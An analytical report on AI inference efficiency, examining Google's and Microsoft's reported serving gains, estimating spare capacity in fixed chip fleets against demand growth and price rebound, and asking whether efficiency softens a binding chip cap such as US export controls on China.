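Google reported that energy per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, the largest gain any operator has reported for a whole product. It attributed a factor of 23 to the models and 1.4 to utilization, which multiply to 32 and so account for almost all of the gain. Google's paper also lists newer chips as a cause, so either they contributed little or part of the factor of 23 came from them.

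The paper does not break the factor of 23 down further, but it mentions mixture-of-experts designs, distilled models such as Gemini Flash, lower precision and speculative decoding. It says mixture-of-experts alone reduces computation and data transfer 10- to 100-fold, so multiplying that by the other gains would give more than 23, unless much of that saving came before May 2024.

Using a median can also exaggerate a change in energy per prompt. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by it, and takes the figure for the model that handles the middle prompt. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and a large one uses 5 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the median falls 25-fold, but the average falls by only 17%. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy,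 which makes the average a poor guide to a typical user's impact. The operator still has to provide chips for those prompts, so the average matters more for capacity.

The paper also reports that accelerators in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres used 0.10 Wh per median prompt, compared with 0.14 Wh across the fleet. If every data centre matched the best ones, accelerator energy per prompt would fall by a factor of 1.4. Elsworth and colleagues associate the difference with higher utilization, but they selected the data centres by energy per prompt, so some may have used less energy because they had newer chips.

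Google's cost figures show a slower decline. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai reported that Google had lowered the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025 through "model optimizations, efficiency and utilization improvements". That is a 4.5-fold gain per dollar, not per chip, and he did not define the unit. An earlier claim implies a similar pace of 4.6-fold a year. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, the cost of a query to AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results, had fallen by 90% in 18 months by late 2024, even though the Gemini model had doubled in size.

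Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs in general fall by 30% a year. If Google's computing costs fell at that rate in 2025, better models and better serving account for the remaining gain of about 3.2-fold. This is close to the roughly threefold a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the prices of open models. The agreement may be partly luck, because Google's costs depend on when it bought its chips and how it spreads their cost over the years.

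The 2026 figures are harder to use. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that the cost of core AI responses in Google's search products had fallen by more than 30% since the company upgraded them to Gemini 3, and he credited both hardware and engineering. A new model usually starts with immature software, so part of the fall may only have reversed a cost increase caused by the upgrade.

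Google's later cost figures are even less informative about a fixed stock of accelerators, because they may include savings from its newest inference chip, the TPU 8i. Pichai said the chip delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, which would cut the cost of a response by 44% with no other change. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said the cost of AI Mode responses was at its lowest since launch. Google was already offering the new chip to its cloud customers by then.

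### Microsoft's figures

Microsoft has come closer to reporting a same-chip gain. In July 2025, it said that software improvements alone had raised the tokens it got from the same GPU by 90% in a year. It did not say whether users received their answers at the same speed or whether the number format had changed. This is still the best evidence from a large operator, because it excludes gains from new chips and counts tokens per GPU instead of dollars. It also shows that Microsoft's slack on that work was at least 1.9 in mid-2024, when it was already one of the world's largest operators.

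Microsoft's next figure covered a single quarter. In October 2025, BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* listed a 30% increase in tokens per GPU for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models. Four such quarters would give a 2.9-fold gain, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 only in August, so engineers were probably still making the easy early improvements. Microsoft also started using a large cluster of new GB300 chips around the same time. If some of the traffic moved to them, average output per GPU would have risen without any change in software.

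Later reports covered particular workloads. On its January call, Microsoft (2026) reported 50% more throughput on one workload. In April, it claimed a 40% improvement for the most used models in its Copilot assistants. MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* attributes the 40% improvement to both software and hardware work.

In July 2026, Microsoft said it had increased the throughput of Copilot workloads fourfold "since the start of the year". Nadella presented this as an example of getting more from infrastructure the company already had. If the April figure covered the first months of 2026 and the same workloads, throughput must have almost tripled in the next three months. Changes to serving software alone are unlikely to explain that gain on a service that engineers had been tuning for years.

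The phrase more naturally refers to the calendar year, because Nadella said "last fiscal year" elsewhere in the same remarks. But it may refer to Microsoft's fiscal year, which began in July 2025. In that case, the gains of 30%, 50% and 40% would multiply to 2.7 by April if they applied to the same work, leaving a more plausible factor of 1.5 for the last quarter.

On either reading, the fourfold figure combines several causes. Nadella credited "silicon, systems, and software". Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip was by then running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's, and he did not say the throughput was per GPU. Growth in use could also have helped. Paid Copilot seats rose from over 20 million in April to over 30 million in July, and a busier service can fill larger batches on each chip. Slower answers probably don't explain the gain, since Microsoft reported cutting Copilot's latency by 25%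 in the latest quarter.

Microsoft did gain some capacity through efficiency. Chief financial officer Amy Hood said efficiency gains across the company's processors and GPUs were one reason revenue at Azure, its cloud business, beat expectations. She did not say how much capacity the gains had freed.

Microsoft said little about individual chips in October 2026. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* mentions better utilization of existing infrastructure but gives no figure. It also reports Nadella's claim that GitHub Copilot Fusion, a new coding product, costs up to 77% less, which would be a gain of up to 4.3-fold per dollar, but with a different product. Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that 90% of Copilot queries now use a mode that automatically picks a model for each task, so any later gain in Copilot's throughput will depend partly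 on which models the mode picks.

The next table converts the main claims into factors. Google published its method for the energy figure. Executives gave the other figures on earnings calls, with little or no explanation of how the companies measured them.

| Company and period | Reported change | Gain | What else changed, or may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 18 months to late 2024 | 90% lower cost per AI Overviews query | 10 | Models, chips, prices |
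| Google, year to May 2025 | 33-fold less energy per median prompt | 33 | Models, chips, mix of prompts |
| Google, 2025 | 78% lower serving cost per unit | 4.5 | Models, chips, prices |
| Google, early 2026 | Over 30% lower cost per core AI response | Over 1.4 | Chips, prices |
| Microsoft, year to July 2025 | 90% more tokens per GPU | 1.9 | Possibly speed for each user and number format |
| Microsoft, quarter to September 2025 | 30% more tokens per GPU on two models | 1.3 | Possibly chips |
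| Microsoft, reported January 2026 | 50% more throughput on one workload | 1.5 | Possibly chips |
| Microsoft, reported April 2026 | 40% more throughput on the most used Copilot models | 1.4 | Chips |
| Microsoft, 2026 to July | Fourfold throughput on Copilot workloads | 4 | Chips, models, number of users |

Only the 90% figure clearly excludes gains from new hardware, so an operator with a fixed stock of accelerators could not expect to match the other figures in full.

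### An estimate for 100,000 chips

How much a fleet of 100,000 chips could gain depends mainly on how well its operator already runs it. Three hypothetical fleets cover most of the range:

- The untuned fleet runs 16-bit models on an old engine that reserves the maximum memory for every request. It repeats prefill for every turn of a conversation, and its chips are busy 30% of the time.
- The ordinary fleet runs 8-bit models on a standard engine with paged memory, and its chips are busy 60% of the time.
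- The well-tuned fleet also stores its caches in 4 bits, adjusts speculative decoding to the load and reuses nearly all repeated input. Its chips are busy 80% of the time.

The table below is an original calculation, not a measurement from any operator. Its factors come from the evidence on each technique, and each range runs from a cautious value to an optimistic one:

| Source of gain | Untuned | Ordinary | Well tuned |
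|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens for each byte read | 2–4 | 1.1–1.4 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Faster serving software | 1.2–1.7 | 1.1–1.4 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Reuse of stored caches | 1.0–1.6 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.0 |
| Less idle time | 1.6–2.7 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Total with the same models | 3.8–29 | 1.5–3.5 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Chips needed for that output without the gains | 380,000–2.9 million | 145,000–350,000 | 100,000–130,000 |
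| Change of model | 1.2–2.4 | 1.2–2.4 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Total with a change of model | 4.6–71 | 1.7–8.5 | 1.0–1.7 |

The first row treats paged memory, fewer bits per number and speculative decoding as a single gain because they relieve the same bottleneck. The range for the untuned fleet comes from the formula for step time. Eight H100s with 16-bit numbers and the old memory management would produce about 2,200 to 3,000 tokens per second per chip. Paging and 8-bit numbers would raise that to 5,900, and 4-bit caches would raise it further to 8,400. The ordinary fleet gains 1.1-fold if only speculation helps and 1.4-fold from 4-bit caches. The 1.1-fold gain for the well-tuned fleet is a guess and would require a better drafter.

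The software factors are based on MLPerf benchmark results. In tests without a latency target, output rose 1.2-fold on Llama 3.1 405B and 1.7-fold on DeepSeek R1 in seven months. For the ordinary fleet, the lower value is the 9% that Lambda gained from a software update, and the upper value is the Llama 3.1 405B gain expressed as an annual rate. A fleet of older chips may gain less.

The upper values for cache reuse come from applying the 3.5-fold gain in the coding example to half of the untuned fleet's chip time and a fifth of the ordinary fleet's. A fleet whose users never repeat input gains nothing from cache reuse.

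The idle-time factors assume that the untuned fleet reaches a busy share of 48%, the average Alibaba achieved with Aegaeon, or at best 80%. They assume that the ordinary fleet reaches 70% to 90% and the well-tuned fleet at most 90%. These gains require enough requests to fill the extra time.

The range of 1.2 to 2.4 for a change of model comes from the earlier example of the 8-billion-parameter model and counts only finished tasks. The well-tuned fleet probably already sends easy requests to small models, so it gets at most the 1.3-fold gain from the cautious routing example.

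An operator would reach the top of a range only if every technique worked at its best. With the same models, the geometric midpoint of the ordinary fleet's range is about 2.3x. As a rough check, the ordinary fleet's range without the idle-time row is 1.2x to 2.4x, and Microsoft's 90% gain (1.9x) falls inside it.

The untuned column describes a university cluster or a collection of small owners better than a single company with 100,000 chips. Google and Microsoft have engineers working on all of these techniques, so their current slack with the same models probably lies between the ordinary and well-tuned columns. A country whose chips mostly belong to such companies would have far less slack, on average, than its least efficient operators.

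### Physical ceilings

However good the software becomes, filling idle time can raise output at most 1.67-fold for the ordinary fleet and 1.25-fold for the well-tuned one.

Arithmetic speed also limits an H100 to about 14,100 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter model. In the tests described earlier, an H100 reached at most 70% of its peak arithmetic speed, so the practical limit is about 9,900. Speculative decoding can't raise either limit, because rejected guesses also require arithmetic.

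These limits allow a second check on the table. In the ideal example, a chip in the ordinary fleet produces 5,900 tokens per second when busy, or 3,500 averaged over the day. If it produced 9,900 when busy and were busy 90% of the time, its daily average would be 2.5 times as high. At the full peak with no idle time, the average would be four times as high. Real chips with ordinary software fall short of 5,900, so they have somewhat more room for improvement.

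With long texts, the chip reaches the limit of its memory bandwidth much sooner. At 32,000 tokens per user, each cache is 5.2 GB, and an H100 can read about 640 such caches per second. Ordinary decoding reads one cache per token and already generates 570 tokens per second in the ideal case, so larger batches and faster kernels could add at most 12%. To go further, the operator has to store the cache in fewer bits, check several tokens each time it is read, or use a model that reads less of the text.

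The arithmetic ceiling does not limit prefix caching or a change of model in the same way as other gains. Prefix caching lets the chip skip work, so its benefit depends on how much input repeats. Switching to a model that needs fewer operations per token raises the ceiling itself. With 8 billion parameters, the ceiling on an H100 rises to about 124,000 tokens per second. No known formula gives the smallest model that can do a particular task.

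## How fast growing demand uses up the slack

How long a fixed stock's slack lasts depends on how fast demand grows and how fast engineers find further gains.

### The time until slack runs out

Suppose an operator's chips just meet demand today. If today's demand counts as 1, the most the chips could do with known methods is S, the slack. Demand grows by a factor of g each year, and new methods raise the maximum by a factor of e each year. After t years, demand is g^t and the maximum is S × e^t. Slack runs out when the two are equal:

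g^t = S × e^t

Dividing both sides by e^t and taking logarithms gives the time in years:

t = ln S ÷ ln(g ÷ e)

If e is at least as large as g, the maximum keeps up with demand and the slack never runs out. Otherwise, the formula gives these times in months:

| Yearly growth in demand (g) | Further yearly gains (e) | S = 1.3 | S = 2.3 | S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 16 |
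| 4 | 1 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 35 | 67 |

With unchanged models, 1.3 is the top of the previous section's range for a well-tuned fleet, and 2.3 is the midpoint of its range for an ordinary fleet.

A larger slack adds little time when demand grows fast. If demand grows tenfold a year and efficiency stops improving, doubling S from 5 to 10 adds less than four months. When g and e are close, a small error in either matters much more. With S = 5 and g = 4, the slack lasts over five years if e is 3 but only 2.3 years if e is 2.

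The value of e must exclude any gain already counted in S. The threefold yearly gain estimated earlier from open-model prices partly overlaps with S, so the rows with e = 3 are probably too optimistic.

The formula also assumes that engineers deliver each gain by the time customers need it. Tenfold yearly growth requires 21% more output every month, and an operator that can't tune its service that quickly will run short of capacity before it has used up its slack. An operator that already turns customers away also has less time. If customers want 1.5 times what the chips now deliver, a slack of 5 leaves room for demand to grow only 3.3-fold, which at tenfold yearly growth takes six months instead of eight.

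### Growth in tokens

Google publishes the most regular figures on demand. They count the tokens that customers process by connecting their own software directly to Google's models through an API (application programming interface). The series starts with Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and the latest figure comes from ENTER.CO's *Resultados de Alphabet* (2026), a Colombian news article:

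| Quarter | API tokens per minute | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 10 billion | 1.4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over 16 billion | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 22 billion | 1.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 32 billion | 1.5 |

That is a 4.6-fold increase in a year. Demand could have grown faster, because the figure covers only what Google served, and Pichai said in July that the company was still "supply constrained". Google also added chips during the year, so the increase doesn't show how much of the growth a fixed stock could have handled.

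Some figures are much higher, such as the investor Tunguz's calculation of a 52-fold rise in Google's tokens between December 2024 and the end of 2025. He labels the final figure "annualized", but it is a monthly total, since 10 billion tokens per minute is about 430 trillion per month. He is therefore comparing two monthly totals, as he should, but he doesn't show that the earlier one covers the same traffic.

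Spending on APIs gives a second estimate. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' API spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, a pace equivalent to 5.8-fold a year. In the paper's own data, the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, so token use probably grew about as fast as spending.

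A single company can grow faster than the market. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. If that pace lasted a year, revenue would grow 37-fold. Some of the new customers probably came from competitors, though, and revenue also rises when customers choose more expensive models. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew much more slowly, 3.8-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, according to its IPO prospectus.

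### More users, more tasks and longer tasks

Token growth has three components:

growth in tokens = growth in users × growth in tasks per user × growth in tokens per task

User growth has a limit. Google's Gemini app grew about 5%, from 950 million monthly users in July 2026 to one billion by October, while API traffic rose 45% over roughly the same period. The two figures describe different products, but they suggest that new consumers explain little of the recent growth in API traffic.

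Existing customers are using more tokens. In April, Pichai reported that 330 cloud customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in the past year. By July, there were nearly 500. These customers may be running more tasks or longer ones, and Google doesn't report the two separately.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that the average input per request on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew from about 1,500 to over 6,000 tokens, and the average output from about 150 to 400. They describe this in the text as growth over the past year, but date it from early 2024 in one chart's caption. If the caption is right, inputs grew about 2.2-fold a year and outputs about 1.7-fold.

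Programming accounts for most of the longer inputs. Requests to write or repair code often exceed 20,000 input tokens, and programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to over half by the end of the year. Longer outputs come mostly from reasoning models, which handled almost none of the tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by its end.

These figures understate the growth in tokens per task, because an agent makes many requests to complete one task. Suppose a developer who used to ask a model one question with 2,000 tokens now gives an agent a job that takes 30 requests of 20,000 tokens each. Tokens per request have grown tenfold and tokens per task 300-fold. An operator that sees only requests would mistake the 30-fold growth in requests for growth in the number of tasks.

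### Why cached tokens inflate the count

Most token counts add input and output together, including input that the server has already processed and stored. For agents, this exaggerates the work considerably. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history at every step and resends the whole history each time. After 50 steps, it has sent 2.55 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 were new. After 100 steps, the total has roughly quadrupled to 10.1 million, while the new input has doubled to 200,000.

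The difference in chip time is smaller, because the chip still reads the stored cache for every token it writes. The 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s gives an idea of the size. A short chat with 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens takes about 0.19 chip-seconds. The 140,000-token coding request from the earlier example compares with it as follows:

| | Relative to the short chat |
|---|---|
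| Tokens counted | 70 |
| Chip time without cache reuse | 72 |
| Chip time with perfect cache reuse | 20 |

The token count is a fair measure of the work only when nothing is reused, and with perfect reuse it overstates the work 3.4-fold. In the extreme case where all of Google's additional API tokens came from requests like this with perfect reuse, a 4.6-fold rise in tokens would only have doubled the chip time needed.

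Token counts can also understate the growth in chip demand if usage shifts toward tokens that take more chip time, such as output tokens and tokens from larger models. The blogger asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that companies upgrade to better models as prices fall. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. If the better models take more chip time per token, chip demand grew faster than token counts.

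Measuring spending partly corrects for both problems, because providers usually charge least for cached input and more for output and for better models. The API spending estimate of 5.8-fold growth a year is therefore some evidence that chip demand grew several-fold in 2025, although spending also depends on profit margins.

A plausible range for g, measured in chip time at constant efficiency, is 2 to 6. An operator with a slack of 2.3 and no further efficiency gains would use it up in 14 months if g is 2, and in less than six months if g is 6. If g is 2 and the operator at least doubled its efficiency every year, the slack would never run out.

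### Rebound

When chips produce tokens more efficiently, tokens become cheaper and customers buy more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect, and the calculations so far leave it out. If the rebound is so large that total use of the resource rises, it is known as the Jevons paradox.

The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose efficiency doubles and competition halves the price per token:

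| Price elasticity | Tokens demanded | Chip time demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 | 1.72 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 1.15 |

Each token takes half as much chip time, so demand for chips falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one.

Rebound also shortens the time that slack lasts. If an operator uses all its slack and lowers its price in proportion, demand immediately rises by a factor of S raised to the power of the elasticity. With S = 5 and an elasticity of 0.5, demand rises 2.2-fold, which leaves only a factor of 2.2 for later growth, so the slack lasts half as long. At an elasticity of one, the price cut uses up all the slack at once.

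If the growth rate g comes from past data, it needs no further correction for customers' response to falling prices. Prices for a given quality fell throughout 2025, so the observed growth already includes that response.

### Published estimates of elasticity

Demirer and colleagues have the most careful estimate for language models. Several companies often host the same open model on OpenRouter, and their prices change from day to day. The researchers compared how many tokens each host sold at different prices and found an elasticity just above one. Some of the customers who respond to a price cut are only switching from another host, which adds nothing to total demand. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and the researchers conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They also warn that their method can't fully rule out hosts changing prices in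 response to demand.

In a student study at New York University, Lisk (2026) estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 for groups of models from the same provider. The estimate depends on the assumed number of potential purchases that customers don't make. With a smaller assumed market, the elasticity is 1.10, which would reverse the conclusion about chip demand.

Aubakirova and colleagues report a far lower figure. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But these are different models, and the expensive ones are usually better. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $2 per million tokens and was among the most used models, while some models that cost a few cents had hardly any users. So we can't use the figure to predict what would happen if the same model became cheaper.

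All three estimates rely on narrow data. The first and third use data from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the inference market, according to Nagle and Yue (2025). Its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, who may respond to prices more than large companies do.

Older studies of cloud computing don't settle the question either. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists estimates of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 for groups of rented virtual machines, and about 0.5 for another virtual machine market. Renting a virtual machine is quite different from buying tokens, and the highest estimate comes from a young market where many customers were still finding uses for the service.

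*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates the price of tokens falling by half and reports an elasticity of 1.42, which it describes as confirming the Jevons paradox. Because the figure comes from a simulation, it reflects the model's assumptions and is not a measurement.

The long-run elasticity is probably higher than the short-run one, because people need time to find new uses. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that cheaper tokens make new kinds of agent worth running, so a service can become more efficient and still be congested. Aubakirova and colleagues see some signs of this in the cheapest capable models, which developers built into many products and used for longer inputs and more attempts. Daily price changes can't capture such effects. The evidence fits an elasticity somewhat below one in the short run and around or above one over several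 years, but nobody has measured the long-run value.

### When the number of chips can't rise

The usual account of rebound assumes that operators can buy more chips when demand for them rises. When the stock is fixed and fully used, stronger demand raises the price of chip time instead.

Suppose efficiency doubles on such a stock and demand is otherwise unchanged. The operator has twice as many tokens to sell and must lower the price until customers want them all. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall by 75%, so hourly revenue per chip halves. At 1.2, the price has to fall by only 44%, and revenue per chip rises by 12%. Rebound doesn't cancel the gain in output, since the same chips deliver twice as many tokens in both cases, but it does affect who profits from the gain.

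If demand is growing at the same time, efficiency may only slow a rise in prices. Suppose customers want four times as many tokens at any given price, but efficiency has only doubled output. At an elasticity of 0.78, the price per token has to rise 2.4-fold to reduce demand to match output, and customers give up the uses they value least first.

Operators can also keep their prices unchanged and ration the service through usage limits, waiting lists or smaller models. An efficiency gain then serves people who were already waiting, and no price cut attracts new demand. So for a fleet with a queue, the original formula is more accurate than the version with rebound, provided that S is reduced for the demand already waiting. "Running out" in the formula means that the operator can no longer serve everyone at today's price, although the chips keep working at full output after that date.

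### The chip shortage of 2026

In 2026, the AI industry ran short of chips even though production of AI computing power was rising more than threefold a year, according to CNAS. It reports that chips had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new capacity and concludes that demand "has overwhelmed efficiency gains".

On March 26, Anthropic announced that customers on its free and subscription plans would use up their five-hour limits faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Their weekly limits stayed the same. Anthropic was therefore short of capacity at the busiest hours and wanted customers to move work to quieter ones, which suggests it still had some idle time to fill.

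Rental prices also rose. Chips normally lose value as better ones appear, but CNAS cites data from SemiAnalysis and the research firm Silicon Data indicating that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier. The rental price of the newer B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to over $5.04 in mid-March. Efficiency gains may explain part of the increase, because an H100 that produces more tokens per hour is worth more to renters.

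If inference were the only use for chips, the shortage would imply a high g, because demand would have had to outgrow both the threefold increase in supply and the gains from efficiency. If Microsoft's 90% yearly gain in tokens per GPU is typical, demand would have had to grow more than 5.7-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed stock with a slack of 2.3 and further efficiency gains of 1.9-fold a year would run out of spare capacity in about nine months.

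But companies also want chips for training and research, which take up much of Anthropic's compute spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that deciding which teams get computing power led to the company's most intense internal discussions. CNAS doesn't separate training from inference in its account of the shortage, and the study it cites for its statement about efficiency covers falling inference prices, not chip demand.

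Supply was short partly for reasons unrelated to AI demand that year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and new factories take years to build. TSMC also reserved capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, and Google had reportedly failed to secure enough production for its 2026 targets. Because many buyers were tied to long-term contracts, the chips left for short-term rental may have been a small part of the total, so their price could rise sharply without a comparable shortage across the industry.

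Many claims of scarcity come from interested parties. NVIDIA sells chips to Anthropic and OpenAI, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they would earn four times as much with twice the compute. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race* notes that Pichai presented Google's supply constraints as a sign of momentum. CNAS uses the shortage to argue against chip exports to China. A shortage can also inflate orders. When ordinary chips were scarce after the pandemic, some customers ordered twice what they needed to be sure of getting enough. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he worries about whether AI demand is real.

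The rental prices and usage limits are harder to dismiss, because renters paid the higher prices and Anthropic risked annoying its customers with the limits. Together, they are good evidence that total demand for chips outgrew supply in early 2026, but weaker evidence that inference demand alone outgrew efficiency.

The shortage had not ended by late October. The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that Google was still adding capacity to keep up with demand, and that customers used its new Gemini 4 Argon model much more heavily than Gemini 3 despite limited capacity. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to ENTER.CO. Wei said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and the head of the memory manufacturer SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last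 until 2030.

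## Whether efficiency makes a binding chip cap easier to bear

A binding chip cap is a legal limit on accelerators that is lower than the number a country or company would otherwise own. Someone who favours such a cap could argue that efficiency softens it:

1. When the cap begins to bind, the chips could still do more work than they do.
2. The operators under the cap can get that extra work out of them.
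3. People value the extra work.
4. Demand doesn't absorb the extra capacity at once.
5. The cost of the cap therefore comes later, and is smaller, than the number of missing chips suggests.

### Slack when the cap begins to bind

A cap starts to constrain operators when they are short of chips, and by then they have had good reason to remove waste. Even old chips were in demand during the 2026 shortage. The think tank Institute for Progress, in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), cites NVIDIA's statement that its installed H100-generation chips were "fully utilized" and a similar statement from Google about eight-year-old TPUs.

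But a customer can rent a chip around the clock and still use it inefficiently. Three years after the United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, Alibaba still found waste to remove with Aegaeon, although the saving was only about 3% of its fleet. With unchanged models, the earlier estimate put slack at a factor of about 2.3 for an ordinary fleet and at most 1.3 for a well-tuned one. Some slack would therefore probably remain under a cap, but the best operators would have little.

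### Who can use the slack

Much of the slack may belong to owners who can't use it. In the earlier example of two equal operators, one running at 90% of its attainable output and the other at 30%, total output could rise by about 70% if both reached 100%, but by only 8% if the less efficient operator changed nothing.

Somala's *Ban the H20* describes Chinese companies that bought chips in 2023 to build language models and then gave up, leaving capacity underused in scattered clusters. He argues that such clusters are poor for training large models but good enough for inference. Small owners can also install free serving engines or rent their chips to a better operator, and a cap that raises rental prices gives them more reason to do either.

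These changes take time, so a cap that takes effect immediately hurts more than one announced a year ahead. But an early announcement lets buyers stockpile. According to Somala, Chinese companies had already stockpiled H800s when the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023.

### Extra tokens and useful work

An operator might raise output 50% by filling idle hours, but many of those hours are at night, when fewer people want answers. If the added work is worth 30% as much as daytime work, the 50% rise in output adds only 15% to total value. Smaller models can also produce more tokens while completing fewer tasks.

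Better batching, cache reuse and faster kernels avoid most of these problems, because the same model gives essentially the same answers at any hour. The extra work will still be worth somewhat less per token than the existing work, since customers presumably pay first for the uses they value most.

### Demand and the size of the cost

If demand grows tenfold a year and efficiency then stops improving, demand uses up a 2.3-fold slack in about four months. The benefit continues after that, because the chips still do 2.3 times as much work as before. But operators would also have become more efficient without a cap, so the right comparison is with what they would have produced in that case.

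Suppose that the number of chips would triple in a year without the cap and that efficiency raises output per chip 2.3-fold in either case. In units of today's output, the cap then costs:

| Demand after a year | Output per chip | Output without the cap | Output under the cap | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Unchanged | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.3 times higher | 3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | Unchanged | 3 | 1 | 2 |
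| 10 | 2.3 times higher | 6.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

When demand triples, efficiency removes about two thirds of the loss, but when demand grows tenfold, efficiency more than doubles it, because each missing chip could have done more work. Efficiency leaves the loss unchanged when demand grows 4.3-fold, which is within the earlier estimate of two- to sixfold growth a year. Efficiency may change the value of the lost work less than the amount. If every doubling of output were worth the same, the cap would reduce the value of output equally with or without the efficiency gain in the high-demand case.

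A cap may also push operators to find efficiency gains they would otherwise have ignored. If companies without a cap had raised output per chip only 1.5-fold, the loss in the last row would be 2.2 instead of 4.6. Efficiency therefore delays the loss from a cap by months or perhaps a few years, but it reduces the loss only if demand grows moderately or the cap causes much of the improvement.

### China as a partial test

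China is the closest real case to a binding chip cap, and its companies have found large savings. Somala credits DeepSeek's attention design with shrinking the KV cache by over 90%. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that DeepSeek sold access to its R1 model for roughly 4% of the price of OpenAI's o1, a comparable reasoning model.

Somala puts R1's inference costs at about a 27th of o1's. He calculates that a country with a fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the efficiency could run twice as much inference. The arithmetic is correct, but the 27-fold figure is close to the ratio of the two prices, so it probably includes OpenAI's profit margin. It also compares different models. Since DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could copy them and keep their advantage in chips. Rhodium Group expects these companies to use the savings to build bigger models instead of buying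 fewer chips.

Chinese companies kept looking for more hardware. Tencent and ByteDance ordered far more of NVIDIA's H20 chips after DeepSeek released its models, according to Somala, as one would expect if cheaper inference made new uses worthwhile. DeepSeek acknowledged that limited access to GPUs held it back, and even after its improvements it ran its models on all its servers during the day.

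By January 2026, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, compared with NVIDIA's stock of 700,000. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, the orders were worth over $54 billion. Companies with plenty of spare computing capacity probably wouldn't spend that much on inference alone. But some of the orders were probably for training, and buyers often order more than they need during a shortage. The orders also don't show whether Chinese users faced longer waits, higher prices or stricter usage limits.

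#### Why the test isn't clean

China's stock of chips kept growing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from a Washington think tank, projected that China would have about 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States:

| Source of China's chips | Number |
|---|---|
| A800 and H800, sold before the 2023 ban | 790,000 |
| H20 and B20, projected for 2024 and 2025 | 1.9 million |
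| Huawei's Ascend chips, projected for 2024 and 2025 | 1.9 million |

On these figures, the number of chips rose almost sixfold in two years. The projection assumed that deliveries would go ahead despite changing export rules. It left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says smuggling is reportedly widespread and names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged transit points.

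The limit on each chip also loosened in January 2026, when the United States opened the way for sales of the H200. Until then, the H20 had been the most powerful chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) puts the H200 at about six times the H20's power. CNAS (2026) estimates that the new rule allows sales equal to nearly 900,000 H200s. The Institute for Progress puts the sales limit at up to one million chips, which would give Chinese AI companies about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026.

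China therefore shows how companies cope when they have fewer and weaker chips than their competitors but their stock is still growing. Coping with a fixed stock would be much harder.

### How the design of a cap changes the slack

A cap can limit the number of chips or their combined computing performance. US rules measure performance by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

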